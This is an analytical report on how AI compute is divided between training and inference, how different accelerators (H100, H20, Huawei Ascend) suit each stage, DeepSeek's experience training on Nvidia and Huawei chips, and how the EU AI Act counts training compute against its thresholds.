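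Whether more training or longer thinking takes less compute depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a developer has spent 10²³ FLOP on reinforcement learning, within the range estimated for R1, and can either increase that tenfold or let the model think three times as long. By Ord's rule, both bring the same improvement. The extra training takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, lengthening an answer from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Longer thinking therefore takes less compute until the model has given about 600 million answers, after which more training takes less. A government or company that needs a few very hard problems solved would use far less compute by letting the model think longer.

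Inference compute can no longer substitute for training when the model lacks necessary knowledge, almost never finds a correct approach, or can't recognise the right answer among many attempts. Training can ease the first two limits. On all six tests where McFadyen and colleagues compared generations, newer models solved more of the tasks at least twice in five attempts, and on four of the tests they also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving with larger token budgets. Within the range tested, more tokens would not have let the older models catch up.

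## What makes one accelerator better than another for reasoning models

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic. With the same program, data and number format, 10²⁵ FLOP produce essentially the same model on a slow chip as on a fast one. A better chip does the work sooner or more cheaply, and it makes possible runs that would otherwise take years or break down too often. *HetRL* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning on a mixture of chip types had about the same accuracy, after the same number of training steps, as models trained on chips of one type.

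### When the chip does affect the model

A chip can only use the number formats its designers built into it. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, doesn't support FP8 but does support 8-bit integers. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) converted R1 to 8-bit integers and found it about as accurate as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. So the 910C can run such a model with 8-bit numbers, but training is more sensitive to rounding.

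The two common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, also differ in precision. FP16 uses 10 of its bits for precision and BF16 uses 7, so just above 1, neighbouring values are about 0.001 apart in FP16 and 0.008 apart in BF16. Most developers train with BF16 because it can represent much larger and smaller numbers, but its coarser rounding increases the training-inference mismatch that Khatri and colleagues reduced with 32-bit arithmetic. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that switching to FP16 greatly reduces this mismatch and improves results with several reinforcement learning algorithms.

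*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that explanation. Its FP16 runs collapsed in much the same way as its BF16 runs, and a schedule that lowered the learning rate stabilised both. At least some of the instability therefore comes from the training method and would occur on any chip. The H100 and the 910C both support FP16 and BF16 anyway. Huawei's older 910A is at a greater disadvantage because it has no matrix units for 32-bit numbers and must approximate 32-bit matrix multiplication with 16-bit arithmetic, as *SGEMM-cube* (2025) explains.

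Finally, chips that fail too often can force a developer to stop a run early or train a smaller model.

### Which stage each property limits

| Property | Where it matters most |
|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | Pretraining, fine-tuning and the updates in reinforcement learning |
| Memory bandwidth (how fast the chip reads its memory) | Writing rollouts and answering users |
| Memory capacity | The number of rollouts a chip can write at once |
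| Links between chips | Pretraining, and all stages for models spread over many chips |
| Power use | The number of chips a site can run, at every stage |
| Failure rate | Long pretraining runs, in which one failure can stop every chip |
| Software | Every stage, especially on newer types of chip |

The three chips below have very different strengths. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with export rules. A teraflop per second (TFLOP/s) is 10¹² FLOP per second.

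| | H100 | H20 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak, TFLOP/s | 989 | 148 | 780 |
| 8-bit peak, TFLOP/s | 1,979 | 296 | about 1,500 (integers) |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| Links to nearby chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 784 GB/s |
| 16-bit FLOP per byte read | 295 | 37 | 244 |

The H100 figures come from Nvidia. Its product page lists twice these peaks because it assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers. The H20's speed and memory come from the technology news site Tom's Hardware. The site's article on Huawei's plans gives the 910C's memory and links, and another article, *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, gives the 910C's 16-bit peak. The 8-bit figure follows from the efficiency that Zuo and colleagues report.

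The last row, the peak divided by the memory bandwidth, is the number of operations a chip must do with each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. An H100 that does fewer than 295 operations per byte spends part of its time waiting for memory.

### Why writing rollouts is different from pretraining

A 16-bit parameter is 2 bytes, and generating a token requires 2 FLOP per parameter. A chip generating a single rollout therefore does about 1 FLOP per byte read from memory, far too little to keep its arithmetic units busy. It can't fill the idle time by working on later tokens, because each one depends on the tokens before it.

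The chip can generate several rollouts at once and use each parameter for all of them. An H100 would need about 295 simultaneous rollouts to reach its arithmetic limit, while an H20 would need only 37. Mixture-of-experts models need many more. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert processes one token in 32 on average, and an H100 would need about 9,400 rollouts. This is one reason companies spread such models over many chips. According to Zuo and colleagues, DeepSeek uses groups of 144 H800s to generate text.

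Generating many rollouts at once also takes memory, because each rollout needs its own stored results from earlier tokens, and these grow with the chain of thought.

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens together and use each parameter for all of them. Arithmetic therefore usually limits the speed. Pretraining also needs fast links between chips, because they must combine their parameter adjustments after each step and, if the model is too large for one chip, exchange intermediate results during the step.

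Zuo and colleagues measured how fast Huawei's Ascend 910C processes prompts and generates output when running DeepSeek-R1. Processing a prompt resembles pretraining because all the tokens are known in advance. Each chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens a second but generated only 1,943 output tokens a second. Assuming 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the chip reached 33 percent of its 8-bit peak when processing prompts and 10 percent when generating output.

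DeepSeek's H800s each generated 1,850 tokens a second, slightly fewer than the 910C. But the H800 figure is an average over real traffic, while the 910C figure comes from a benchmark by engineers at Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow.

### A pretraining run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days

A run of this size takes about three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so at a utilisation of 25 percent a developer would need

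10²⁵ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 5,200 H100s.

For pretraining on H800s, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent. Applied to all three chips, that range gives the following numbers:

| Chip | 15% utilisation | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8,700 | 5,200 | 3,700 |
| Ascend 910C | 11,000 | 6,600 | 4,700 |
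| H20 | 57,900 | 34,800 | 24,800 |

At equal utilisation, the developer needs 27 percent more 910Cs than H100s, but almost seven times as many H20s. But if the H100s ran at 35 percent utilisation and the 910Cs at only 15 percent, the developer would need three times as many 910Cs as H100s. A difference in utilisation could therefore matter much more than the difference in peak speed.

Few measurements are available to narrow this range. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining reached about 34 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak. China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* gives more than 30 percent for training on the 910C, but it is a secondary account and therefore weak evidence that the two chips reach similar levels.

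Utilisation depends heavily on software. Epoch AI expects the real gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips to be wider than their specifications suggest, because Nvidia's software, CUDA, is much more mature than Huawei's CANN. Chip design can also make programming harder. On Huawei's 910A, a program must direct every movement of data between levels of memory, with no automatic cache to make up for poor choices.

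### The same chips writing rollouts

Suppose a model has 32 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, which take up 64 GB, and each rollout needs another 2 GB for its intermediate results (an invented but realistic figure). The chip must read everything in its memory once to generate one more token for every rollout.

An H100 has room for eight rollouts. It can read its 80 GB about 42 times a second, and each read produces one token per rollout, so it generates at most 42 × 8, or about 340, tokens a second. The last column repeats the calculation for a group of eight chips that split the parameters, which leaves more room for rollouts. It excludes the time the chips need to communicate.

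| Chip | Rollouts on one chip | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per chip, in a group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 | 340 | 1,510 |
| H20 | 16 | 670 | 1,830 |
| Ascend 910C | 32 | 800 | 1,500 |

The H20, by far the worst of the three for pretraining, is about 20 percent faster than the H100 in the group of eight. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* similarly claims that one of Nvidia's chips for China runs language models over 20 percent faster than the H100. But to run that fast, the H20 would have to use 79 percent of its peak arithmetic speed, so its real lead would probably be smaller. With shorter rollouts, more would fit in memory, and the H20 would reach its arithmetic limit while the H100 was still well below its own.

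More memory can help even when arithmetic speed stays the same. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, but it has 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. A single H200 could hold 38 of these rollouts and generate about 1,300 tokens a second, nearly four times as many as an H100.

Low utilisation is therefore normal in reinforcement learning. In the single-chip example, the H100 uses 2 percent of its peak arithmetic speed and the H20 uses 29 percent, mostly because the H20's peak is much lower. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. At 20 percent utilisation, 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning would take 140,000 H800-hours, and at 1 percent it would take 2.8 million.

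### Using different chips for different stages

Developers can run each stage of reinforcement learning on the chips that suit it. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used H20s to generate rollouts while H800s updated the model. It tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, using mixed clusters of at most 56 chips.

At rental prices of $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20, the H20 generated 2.72 times as many tokens per dollar as the H800, but the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-effective at updating the model. For the same budget, a cluster combining both chips trained 1.39 times as fast on average as a cluster of H800s and 2.62 times as fast as one of H20s.

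The prices and cost ratios also imply that one H800 did as much training as about nine H20s, although Yan and colleagues list its peak speed as only five times as high. They suggest that training becomes less efficient when spread over many H20s. If an H100 also did the work of nine H20s, the 90-day run would need about 46,000 H20s instead of 34,800.

The H20 generated rollouts about 5 percent more slowly than the H800, so its advantage came from its lower price. Yan and colleagues instead attribute the advantage to its memory bandwidth, which they list as twice the H800's. But with models this small, a chip can hold so many rollouts at once that the H20's slower arithmetic may have cancelled much of the benefit of that bandwidth.

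The mixed cluster of H20s and H800s trained as fast as 24 H800s but cost $86.64 an hour instead of $126.72. At the stated prices, the mixed cluster must have had 24 H20s and 8 H800s, so 24 weaker chips replaced 16 stronger ones and cut the cost by almost a third. Because the connection between the two types was slow, sending the updated parameters to the H20s took 13.5 percent of the training time, compared with 1.9 percent on H800s alone.

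Better scheduling can improve performance as much as better hardware. Yan and colleagues made the original system run 1.63 times as fast on average by optimising how it divided its chips between the two stages, instead of splitting them evenly.

### The current generation

Nvidia's main AI chips in 2026 are the B300, from its Blackwell generation, and the newer Rubin. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. Huawei's current generation is the Ascend 950. Eric Xu of Huawei announced it and two successors in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), and Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the planned specifications.

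| Chip | Planned release | 8-bit peak, TFLOP/s | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 2,000 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028 | 4,000 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

The two versions of the 950 use the same processor with different memory. Huawei sells the PR for reading prompts, which needs little bandwidth, and the DT for writing text and for training. Both support FP8, but their 8-bit peak is about half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and lower than the 910C's peak for 8-bit integers. Epoch AI notes that Huawei made the processor smaller, probably because larger ones are more likely to contain a manufacturing defect.

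In September 2026, Huawei brought the launch of its 960DT chip forward to the first quarter of 2027 and set the 960PR for the third, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Epoch AI still expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in peak speed per chip to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027.

The gap is much narrower for work limited by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI lists the B300 at 8 TB/s and about $40,000, and the 950DT at 4 TB/s and an assumed $20,000, so both offer about the same bandwidth per dollar. But The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent. If Epoch AI's figure doesn't include that increase, the 950DT would offer only about 60 percent as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

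### When adding weaker chips stops working

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that Huawei's system has almost twice the arithmetic speed and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware reports that it uses about four times as much power, or about 2.4 times as much per operation. A developer with plenty of electricity may accept that, but at a site with a fixed power supply, Huawei's chips would do less than half as much work as Nvidia's.

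Huawei plans to connect up to 8,192 of the 950DTs in a single system called the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. One SuperPoD would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 83 days at the utilisation of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, which was 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. Whether it can match that utilisation depends on its links and software. Huawei had planned to release the system only in the last quarter of 2026.

In pretraining, communication limits how far this approach can go. Roughly,

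**time per step = arithmetic / (chips × delivered FLOP/s per chip) + communication.**

Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds of arithmetic and 1 second of communication. With ten times as many chips, the arithmetic takes 1 second but communication still takes 1 second, so training is 5.5 times as fast rather than ten. Adding more chips can't bring the step below 1 second, and communication usually takes longer as the cluster grows. Processing more tokens in each step makes communication a smaller share of the total time, but beyond some point the model learns little more from the extra tokens.

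Failures also become more frequent as the cluster grows. Suppose each chip fails once in five years and each failure wastes 20 minutes of the whole cluster's time. A cluster of 5,200 chips would have a failure about every eight hours and lose 4 percent of its time, while a cluster of 34,800 chips would have one every 75 minutes and lose about a quarter. Larger systems also need longer cables. Xu said that copper cables can connect at most two cabinets and that existing optical cables weren't reliable enough. Huawei claims to have made its optical links 100 times more reliable.

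Generating rollouts is much easier to spread over weaker chips because the rollouts don't depend on one another. Patel and Kourabi point out that the chips don't have to be in the same place, and that companies can use chips that sit idle when few customers are online.

But adding chips to generate other rollouts doesn't make any single rollout finish sooner. When each 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second, each new token in an answer could take up to 50 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds per token, a 32,000-token rollout takes 27 minutes. Zuo and colleagues got the time per token below 15 milliseconds, which would shorten the rollout to under 8 minutes, but each chip's total output fell to 538 tokens a second. Generating as many rollouts per hour at that setting would take 3.6 times as many chips.

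## What developers with weaker chips have achieved

US export controls have created the closest thing to a natural experiment on chips. Chinese developers can read the same published research as American companies, but they have had fewer and often weaker accelerators. The comparison is imperfect, though. Chinese companies can still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds that some use smuggled chips and that all of them have far less money than their American rivals. A Chinese model may therefore fall behind because its developer lacked money, or keep up because its developer had access to Nvidia chips.

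### V3 and R1 on the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800, which does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100. But Nvidia cut the bandwidth between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 GB/s, according to Zhao and colleagues. Slower links are a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models such as these, which send each token to eight experts on different chips and then collect the results.

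DeepSeek reduced this traffic by restricting the router to experts on at most four servers per token. Each token then crosses the slow network between servers at most four times, and the faster links inside each server carry it to its experts. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers, which halved the data. A schedule called DualPipe lets a chip calculate with one batch of tokens while it exchanges data for another.

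In a hypothetical example, a training step needs 10 seconds of arithmetic and 4 seconds of communication. With links 2.25 times slower, communication takes 9 seconds. If the chip does one after the other, the step grows from 14 to 19 seconds. If the two overlap perfectly, the step takes 10 seconds at either link speed, but each chip has to hold about twice as much of the model in memory.

DeepSeek's own figures for the chip-hours used to train V3 are credible because they fit the model's size, its number of training tokens and a normal level of utilisation. The run shows that good engineers can work around slower links between chips, but it did not test whether they can work around slow arithmetic or immature software.

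### The failed training of 2025

Running a finished model on Huawei's chips turned out to be fairly easy. Huawei and DeepSeek installed and tested V3 and R1 on more than 3,000 Ascend chips within a few days around Chinese New Year 2025, according to a book about the chips cited in Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), an article from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press.

Training was much harder. Insiders told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, while adapting to different chips. 36Kr attributes V4's late arrival partly to moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia to Ascend. ChinaTalk, which translated the report, thinks a failed run probably delayed V4 by months.

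All of this comes from anonymous accounts, which don't make clear whether the chips, the software or the training method failed. The same insiders describe disagreements within DeepSeek about the direction of training, and the company was also losing important researchers. The failure is still the best evidence that chip quality matters, because DeepSeek's engineers had already shown with the H800 that they could get a lot out of limited hardware.

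### V4 and the split between training and use

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the simple rule, its pretraining took

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about three times as much as V3's.

DeepSeek said that V4 can run on Huawei's chips, and Huawei said that all its large Ascend systems support the model. Neither statement covers training. Two unnamed people in the semiconductor industry told the New York Times, whose report The Business Times reprinted, that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk also thinks the model probably relied on Nvidia. That is likely, but neither account includes confirmation from DeepSeek, which didn't respond to the New York Times' request for comment.

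The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, shows how far the company had gone in preparing for other hardware. DeepSeek tested a new way of overlapping arithmetic with the exchange of tokens between experts on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. It made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and work such as writing rollouts up to 1.96 times. Communication adds no time as long as

**peak FLOP/s ÷ link speed ≤ arithmetic ÷ data sent.**

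Each expert that processes a token performs 6hd FLOP, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and d is the width of the expert. The chips exchange 3h bytes, one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. That is 2d FLOP per byte, or 6,144 for V4-Pro, so each GB/s of link speed supports 6.1 TFLOP/s. Even half of the 910C's 784 GB/s would support 2,400 TFLOP/s, well above the chip's peak. By this measure Huawei's links are fast enough, although this calculation covers only the traffic between experts.

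V4 also needs less hardware for long chains of thought. With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro does 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as V3.2, and its stored results take up 10 percent as much memory. A chip with little memory can therefore generate many more long answers at once.

### What an Ascend chip earns

By December 2026, DeepSeek was serving a smaller model, V4.1-Flash, to large numbers of users on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. According to DeepSeek's own figures, published in ITHome's *国产算力换挡提速*, users typically wait 0.28 seconds for the first token and then receive 138 tokens a second, with an average input of 98,000 tokens. DeepSeek also reports that each chip brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. The dollar conversion comes from Chu (2026), *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the state-run Global Times.

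These figures allow a rough comparison with Nvidia. In October, DeepSeek reported revenue of $38 per chip-hour, also at off-peak prices, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. The company had then measured performance only on Nvidia chips, so the figure presumably applies to the Blackwell generation. If so, a 950DT earns about 46 percent as much as a Blackwell chip. That is close to the ratio of their memory bandwidths (4 TB/s to 8 TB/s), as expected when memory bandwidth limits text generation. The two measurements may have used different mixes of requests, so the match could partly be coincidence.

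### The claim about GLM-5

According to some accounts, the Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5 model, released in February 2026, only on Huawei chips. DeepSeek counts the next version, GLM-5.1, among the leading open models and considers its own V4-Pro about equal to it on agentic tasks. If those accounts are right, Z.ai has already trained a base model close to the best in China on Huawei chips alone.

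Two Chinese sources cast doubt on the claim that GLM-5 was trained on Huawei chips. In November 2026, Cailian Press wrote that it was still unknown whether a top Chinese model could complete pretraining on domestic chips, and that DeepSeek's V5 would be the first test. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute about training on Ascend chips, lists GLM-5 among models whose later training relied on software for Nvidia or Google chips. Neither source is conclusive, since Cailian Press may not count GLM-5 as a top model and the paper mentions it only in a survey of earlier work. But both Cailian Press and the institute had good reason to celebrate a model trained on Huawei chips if they believed one existed. The claim would be much easier to check if GLM-5's developer published the chip-hours used to train it, as DeepSeek did for V3.

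### Post-training V4-Pro on the 910C

A smaller achievement is better documented. In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a team including Huawei had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, which takes far more memory and communication between chips than adjusting a small added set.

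*SLAI T-Rex* reports that the chips reached 11.67 percent utilisation with openly available software. With better software, the team nearly tripled this to 34.22 percent on the same chips. That is about the same utilisation as DeepSeek reached on the H800, if both figures refer to the 16-bit peak.

Communication took 52 percent of the chips' working time in the profiled run. Only 14.5 percent of that communication time went to exchanging tokens between experts, the part that DeepSeek's formula covers. Most of the rest went to combining partial results and passing data between groups of chips that each held some of the model's layers. DeepSeek's solution for the H800 didn't carry over to this chip, which had different weaknesses. The team decided against the successor to DualPipe because it would have needed too much memory. Each processor had 64 GB and already used up to 54.6 GB.

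The slowest operation was the part of training that calculates how to adjust V4's attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. It took 17 percent of the computing time, but the arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that time because the chip was mostly moving data. Running a finished model doesn't require this operation, which is one reason success with inference is weak evidence of success with training. The team used an AI agent to rewrite the slowest operations, and merged many small ones by hand or with tools. One merged operation ran almost nine times as fast as before.

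The training adapted V4-Pro to operations research, which covers problems such as scheduling and transport planning. The model's average score on four tests in this field rose from 70.2 to 77.3 percent. The training consisted of further pretraining on specialist text and supervised fine-tuning, so it provides no evidence about reinforcement learning on Ascend chips.

It is also weak evidence about long runs. To show that training was stable, the team reports 800 steps with the smaller V4-Flash, each with 128 texts of up to 8,192 tokens. That comes to at most 840 million tokens, while DeepSeek pretrained V4-Flash on 32 trillion, or 38,000 times as many. The run used 128 processors, probably equal to only 64 complete 910Cs, since a complete chip has 128 GB of memory. A cluster this small has few hardware failures, so the test doesn't show how reliably thousands of chips would run for months.

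### The plan for V5

Several people in the industry told the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Cailian Press specifies that the chips would be used for pretraining. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the main hardware.

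The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026) relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on domestic chips was one of the company's biggest strategic bets and had to succeed. He expected Huawei to deliver the chips between the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027, and to catch up with Nvidia's performance within a few years. Epoch AI, however, expects the gap in speed per chip to widen in 2027.

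Outsiders can check only the software part of the plan. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of the main components it had already released for Nvidia chips, including those for matrix arithmetic, attention and communication. ServerNews reports that in October two functions in DeepSeek's inference software still worked only on Nvidia chips. These functions guarantee identical results when a calculation runs twice, which helps engineers find out whether a fault lies in the hardware or the program.

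DeepSeek also plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with a power supply of 1 gigawatt and at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. If all of them worked on one run for 90 days and reached the 17 percent of 8-bit peak that V3's pretraining achieved, they would deliver

160,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.17 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is about 22 times the pretraining compute of V4-Pro, but less than half of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. With the data centre, DeepSeek would no longer be short of compute by its own past standards, but it would still have less than the leading American companies.

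### How far behind the models are

DeepSeek estimates that its V4-Pro model trails the best models by 3 to 6 months. It bases this on reasoning benchmarks, where V4-Pro scored higher than GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but slightly lower than GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI estimates that open models in general trail by about four months. ChinaTalk thinks the gap feels wider than DeepSeek estimates.

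The lag depends on the task. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, V4-Pro came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old by then. It trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge. DeepSeek measured the model's reasoning at its highest effort setting, which a company with few chips may find hard to offer to many users.

A lag of four months is surprisingly small given the difference in compute. If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 2.5-fold in four months. But Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute as V4-Pro's pretraining, or roughly 25 times V4-Pro's total if half of that total went into reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough, because Grok 4 is an older model and nobody outside the leading companies knows how much compute their newest models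 used. Still, the difference in compute seems to be at least ten times larger than a four-month lag would suggest. Better data, more efficient methods and copying from stronger models could all help V4-Pro make up the difference. The benchmarks may also fail to measure some of the capability that extra compute adds.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that chip quality matters little, but the evidence is mixed. V3 supports this explanation for the links between chips, and the Shenzhen team's utilisation supports it for short runs on the 910C. The 2025 failure is evidence against it. So is V4, for which DeepSeek probably used Nvidia chips even though, according to ChinaTalk, it was under more pressure than any other Chinese developer to prove that domestic chips work. Much of the disadvantage may lie in software, which engineers can improve. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators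 for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that even a popular program for running models still had only some of its features on Ascend.

Another possible explanation is that the number of chips is the main limit. DeepSeek has come close to saying so. When it released V4, it said it could serve only a limited number of requests to V4-Pro "due to constraints on high-end compute", and that it expected to cut the price significantly once Huawei shipped the Ascend 950 in volume. In its report on V3.2, it attributed the model's narrower knowledge to less training compute. According to 36Kr, DeepSeek also postponed training a model that generates images or other media because it was short of both compute and cash.

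DeepSeek's training compute has also grown more slowly than the frontier's. It grew threefold in the 16 months or so between V3 and V4, long enough for frontier compute to grow eight- or ninefold. A lack of chips for the final run can't fully explain this, because the 2,048 H800s used for V3 could have pretrained V4-Pro in a little over five months at the same utilisation. The shortage probably limits experiments and serving users more, since together they take far more compute than one final run.

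Chip quality and quantity are also hard to separate. SMIC, which makes some of Huawei's chips, produces a higher share of defective chips than its foreign rivals, so its weaker manufacturing leads to a shortage of usable chips.

The remaining explanation is that followers keep up through published methods and distillation. That would account for why they lag only slightly despite having much less compute, and it is consistent with American accusations of copying. Distillation seems to transfer methods better than facts, so DeepSeek's narrower knowledge could result from either copying or a lack of compute. But DeepSeek isn't only a follower, since it published many of the methods behind V3 and V4, and American companies can use them too.

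On present evidence, a shortage of chips best explains what DeepSeek can't do, and shared methods and copying explain much of why it stays close anyway. Whether chip quality matters for pretraining is still open. Later events could support or weaken each explanation:

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek pretrains V5 on Ascend chips without long delays and with utilisation similar to V3's | Chip quality matters little once the software is good |
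| Huawei delivers the chips, but V5 is late or DeepSeek returns to Nvidia | Quality, including software, is a serious limit |
| The lag shrinks when DeepSeek gets more compute, with no change in its access to American models | Quantity was the main limit |
| The lag grows when American companies publish less or restrict access, although Chinese compute keeps growing | Followers depended on shared methods and copying |

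If DeepSeek published V5's chip-hours and number of training tokens, outsiders could calculate how much work each Ascend chip did, as they can for the H800s that trained V3. These figures would be more useful than benchmark scores alone, which won't separate the effect of chip quality from that of chip quantity, because DeepSeek would be moving to a different kind of chip and getting many more chips at the same time.

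## Legal thresholds based on training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under that threshold. Laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of models above these thresholds have to assess the models' risks and report on them. Whether the thresholds cover the right models depends on which computation counts towards the total and how well the total predicts what a model can do.

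### The European threshold

The AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include all models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left these duties on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

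The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe how the Commission enforces the threshold, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority. A developer has to estimate the model's total training compute before pretraining starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking the total, because the Commission treats all later training by the same company as part of the same model, so an update can push an existing model over the threshold.

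A developer whose model crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can still argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has to prove this, for example with benchmark results. The Commission won't accept safeguards as an argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it then has to show that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Developers of such models have lighter duties, mainly on documentation and copyright.

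### What the Commission counts

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute for pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, even data the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission doesn't mention rollouts in this passage, but the same reasoning would cover them, including the failed ones.

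The Commission excludes several other uses of compute:

- evaluations and safety tests
- exploratory research that contributes only through what people learn from it
- training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- training the teacher model in distillation
- writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

The last exclusion means a developer could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. Excluding the teacher model's training compute matters more. If a model is trained on worked solutions from R1, the compute used to generate those solutions counts if the text stays private, but the compute used to train R1 doesn't count, even though it was more than 10,000 times as much.

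Lawyers disagree about whether the guidelines treat a distilled model as inheriting the compute of the original. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says they do. The Commission's broad definition of a model partly supports this view when one company makes both versions. But the annex on counting compute explicitly excludes the teacher's training, even when the teacher and the student are the same model.

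Developers can calculate training compute with either of the two methods from the start of this report, multiplying parameters by tokens or chips by time. The Commission counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally and accepts an error of up to 30 percent. It gives the formula 6 × parameters × tokens only for dense models. Counting all the parameters of DeepSeek-V3, which is not dense, would wrongly put it far above the threshold.

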